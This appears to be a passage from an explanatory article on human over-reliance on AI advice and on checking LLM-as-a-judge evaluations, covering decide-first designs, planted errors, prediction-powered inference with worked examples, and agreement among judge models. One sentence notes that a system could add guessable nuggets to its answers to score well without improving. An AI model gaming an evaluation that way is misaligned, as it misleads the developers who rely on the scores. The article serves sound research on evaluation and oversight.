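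When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it in 64% of choices if they saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 48% under the other three designs. Those designs raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI were right 49% of the time, so the designs removed less than half of the harm. They made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, and people found them more complex. They also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

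In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read testimonies in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group rated each case before seeing an AI's assessment, and the other group rated it afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, which was wrong in the last case. The table shows the share of people who were right.

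| Judgement | Decided first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement, AI right (correct in both cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Deciding first protected people's initial judgement, but much of the advantage disappeared once they saw the wrong assessment. The remaining difference, 43.2% to 34.2%, could be due to chance. A developer who wants an independent check therefore has to keep the first answer when people revise it. But the last row shows that first answers can be worse when the AI is right, so the revised answer may still be better to act on.

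Dietz cites this study as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a system that goes first, but in the first experiment only 15 of the 76 people who saw the wrong assessment before deciding adopted it. Nearly half chose "medium", so the advice more often made people unsure than persuaded them. In a second experiment, with 260 people and a guilt scale from 0 to 100, seeing the assessment first also had an effect. When the testimonies pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who decided first gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's assessment.

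Researchers have since tried similar methods with language models. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes work in which people first read the material, highlight passages or form their own view. It also cites findings that such measures can make people defer to the machine more. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered yes-or-no questions, saw a language model's answer and then revised their own, which let researchers measure how much the model influenced each person.

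### Showing the explanation only after a disagreement

If the evaluator decides first, she may need to read the model's explanation only when the model disagrees with her. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used a related procedure to label what short texts reveal about their speakers. Annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgements, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model found examples that people missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests the speaker is vegetarian.

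Reviewing only the cases where the evaluator and the judge disagree saves a lot of reading, but it misses the mistakes they share. Suppose the evaluator is right on 80% of 1,000 cases and the judge on 85%, with two possible verdicts in each case. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 290 cases and are both wrong on 30. If they tend to make the same mistakes and are both wrong on 100, they disagree on only 150, so there is less to review but more errors go unnoticed.

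The procedure also can't produce labels for testing the judge. When there are only two possible verdicts, an evaluator who changes her mind after disagreeing with the judge always ends up agreeing with it, so agreement can only rise or stay the same, whoever was right. A third person could settle the disagreements from scratch, as in the study by Thakur and colleagues, but this costs more.

### Planting cases with known answers

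To find out whether reviewers are still paying attention, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* proposes showing them some labels that are deliberately wrong and rewarding them for noticing. Reviewers also miss errors without help, so measuring over-reliance requires a comparison:

over-reliance = error rate with the wrong advice − error rate without advice

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the wrong ingredient 92% of the time, compared with 51% for people without AI on the same meals.

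Zouhar and colleagues found a more favourable result with translations. They garbled part of a text, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and made sure the AI left that part unmarked. Translators missed 29% of these errors when they saw the AI's other markings and 44% when they worked alone, so by this measure the AI helped even with errors it hadn't marked. But in their final scores, translators rated the garbled version below the original only 76% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 86% when working alone.

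An attentive reader would probably notice the squirrels, but a judge model's real mistakes may be much harder to spot. A realistic test of an evaluator who reads justifications would need a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict. Developers could produce one by telling the model which response to favour, as the hints for Con-J did.

Planted cases also take up time and can reduce trust. The translation study used 12 for every 100 passages. Translators accepted 84% of the AI's suggestions in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after. Measuring one person's reliance also takes many planted cases. If an evaluator misses 20% of 30 cases, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. And the method needs a known answer, so it can't test whether someone has deferred to the model about the warmth of a condolence message.

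### Correcting the judge with a blind sample

A developer may only need to know how often a judge is too generous or too strict overall. Evaluators can then label a random sample without seeing the judge's output, and the developer can use their labels to correct the judge's average, a method called prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias, instead of trying to build a better judge.

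Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula:

corrected estimate = p̂ − (1/m) Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of all responses that the judge approves, and m is the number of responses in the blind sample. For each response j in the sample, Ŷⱼ is 1 if the judge approves it and 0 if not, and Yⱼ is defined the same way for the evaluator. The second term is the judge's approval rate on the sample minus the evaluators' rate.

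Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 responses. On a random sample of 200, it approves 82% and blind evaluators approve 70%. The judge is too generous by 12 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is:

80% − (82% − 70%) = 68%

(Strictly, the 80% should leave out the 200 sampled responses, but this changes it by less than 0.1 points.)

The correction works because the sample is random. On average over many such samples, the gap between judge and evaluators equals the gap across all the responses. This holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

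p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (d − g²)/m

In this formula, n is the number of responses in the sample, d is the share of them on which the judge and evaluators disagree, and g is the difference between their approval rates. Suppose that, of the 200 responses in the sample, the judge approves 28 that the evaluators reject and rejects 4 that they approve. Then d is 0.16 and g is 0.12, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. The evaluators' 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 70% with a margin of about 6.4 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the margin by only about one point.

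A judge that disagreed with people more often could even make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's contribution a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = 70% + λ × (80% − 82%)

A weight of 1 gives 68%, as before, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight in this example is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 68.6%.

The result changes if the evaluators read the judge's reasons first. Suppose they then approve 78% of the sample and disagree with the judge on only 12 responses, 10 of which the judge approves and they reject.

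| | Blind evaluators | Evaluators who read the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval rate, all responses | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's approval rate, sample | 82% | 82% |
| Evaluators' approval rate, sample | 70% | 78% |
| Corrected estimate | 68% | 76% |
| Margin of error | ±5.3 points | ±3.4 points |

The judge now seems to be too generous by 4 points instead of 12, so two-thirds of its error is hidden. The margin of error is also smaller, because people who follow the judge disagree with it less often. The developer would report a less accurate estimate with more confidence, and the calculation would not reveal the problem. To detect it, the developer could randomly assign some evaluators to work blind and others to see the reasons, then compare their approval rates.

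A small sample of human or other trusted labels can be enough for some purposes. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank language models on three benchmarks. With such labels on 5% of the data, the method's intervals contained the true value about 89–95% of the time.

The sample has to represent all the responses. Cases that a developer sends to people because the judge's confidence is low aren't representative, since the judge probably makes more mistakes on them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes that earlier preferences don't affect which cases people label next, though newer versions relax this. The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which approvals were wrong, and a judge could approve too much code and too few poems even if its overall rate were exactly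 right.

The corrected estimate is also only as accurate as the blind labels. If the evaluators overlook evidence, as some of Thakur and colleagues' assessors did, the formula counts their mistakes as the judge's. Dietz proposes giving people a more manageable task. Experts list the pieces of information that a good response should contain, called nuggets, and a model checks which responses contain them. For the question about water boiling on Mount Everest, an expert might write "gives the temperature at the summit, about 70°C". The expert doesn't have to grade every response and doesn't see the judge's verdict.

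The model must still detect whether a response contains a nugget, and it can get that wrong. Dietz is also developing tools of this kind, so she isn't neutral. She and her colleagues point out in a paper that if a language model can guess the nuggets, a system can add them to its answers and score well without being better. Nuggets are also easier to write for factual questions than for a poem or a message of sympathy.

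### Can several judges replace the blind sample?

Blind labels cost money, so a developer might instead ask several judge models and trust them when they agree. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agreement matches human judgement. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how thoroughly its analysis covered each step of the legal test, with the court's own reasoning for comparison.

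The judge models agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

The low figures partly reflect how little the students' ratings varied. Most were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 87% were within a point of each other, which leaves few differences for any judge to match. The students and the judge models also ranked three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. The models were generally more consistent than the students, but not on conciseness, where the models' alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. With three students and 22 cases, the study can't establish how far the judge models were from expert opinion.

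A matching average isn't enough to show that a model judge agrees with humans. GPT-5.5's average rating for thoroughness was only 0.01 points lower than the students', yet its correlation with them was just 0.33. On conciseness, Claude was 0.54 points stricter than the students and DeepSeek was 0.44 points more lenient, so the choice of judge could move the average by almost a full point. A sample of blind human ratings would reveal these differences, and the formula could correct for them.

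Models may agree because they are all correct or because they share a bias. In Thakur and colleagues' sample of disagreements, a Llama model agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the human assessors. In the example with 10,000 responses, if a second judge model replaced the blind evaluators and approved 80% of the 200, the "corrected" estimate would be 78%, ten percentage points above the blind evaluators' estimate. Adding more judge models with the same approval rate wouldn't bring the two estimates closer.
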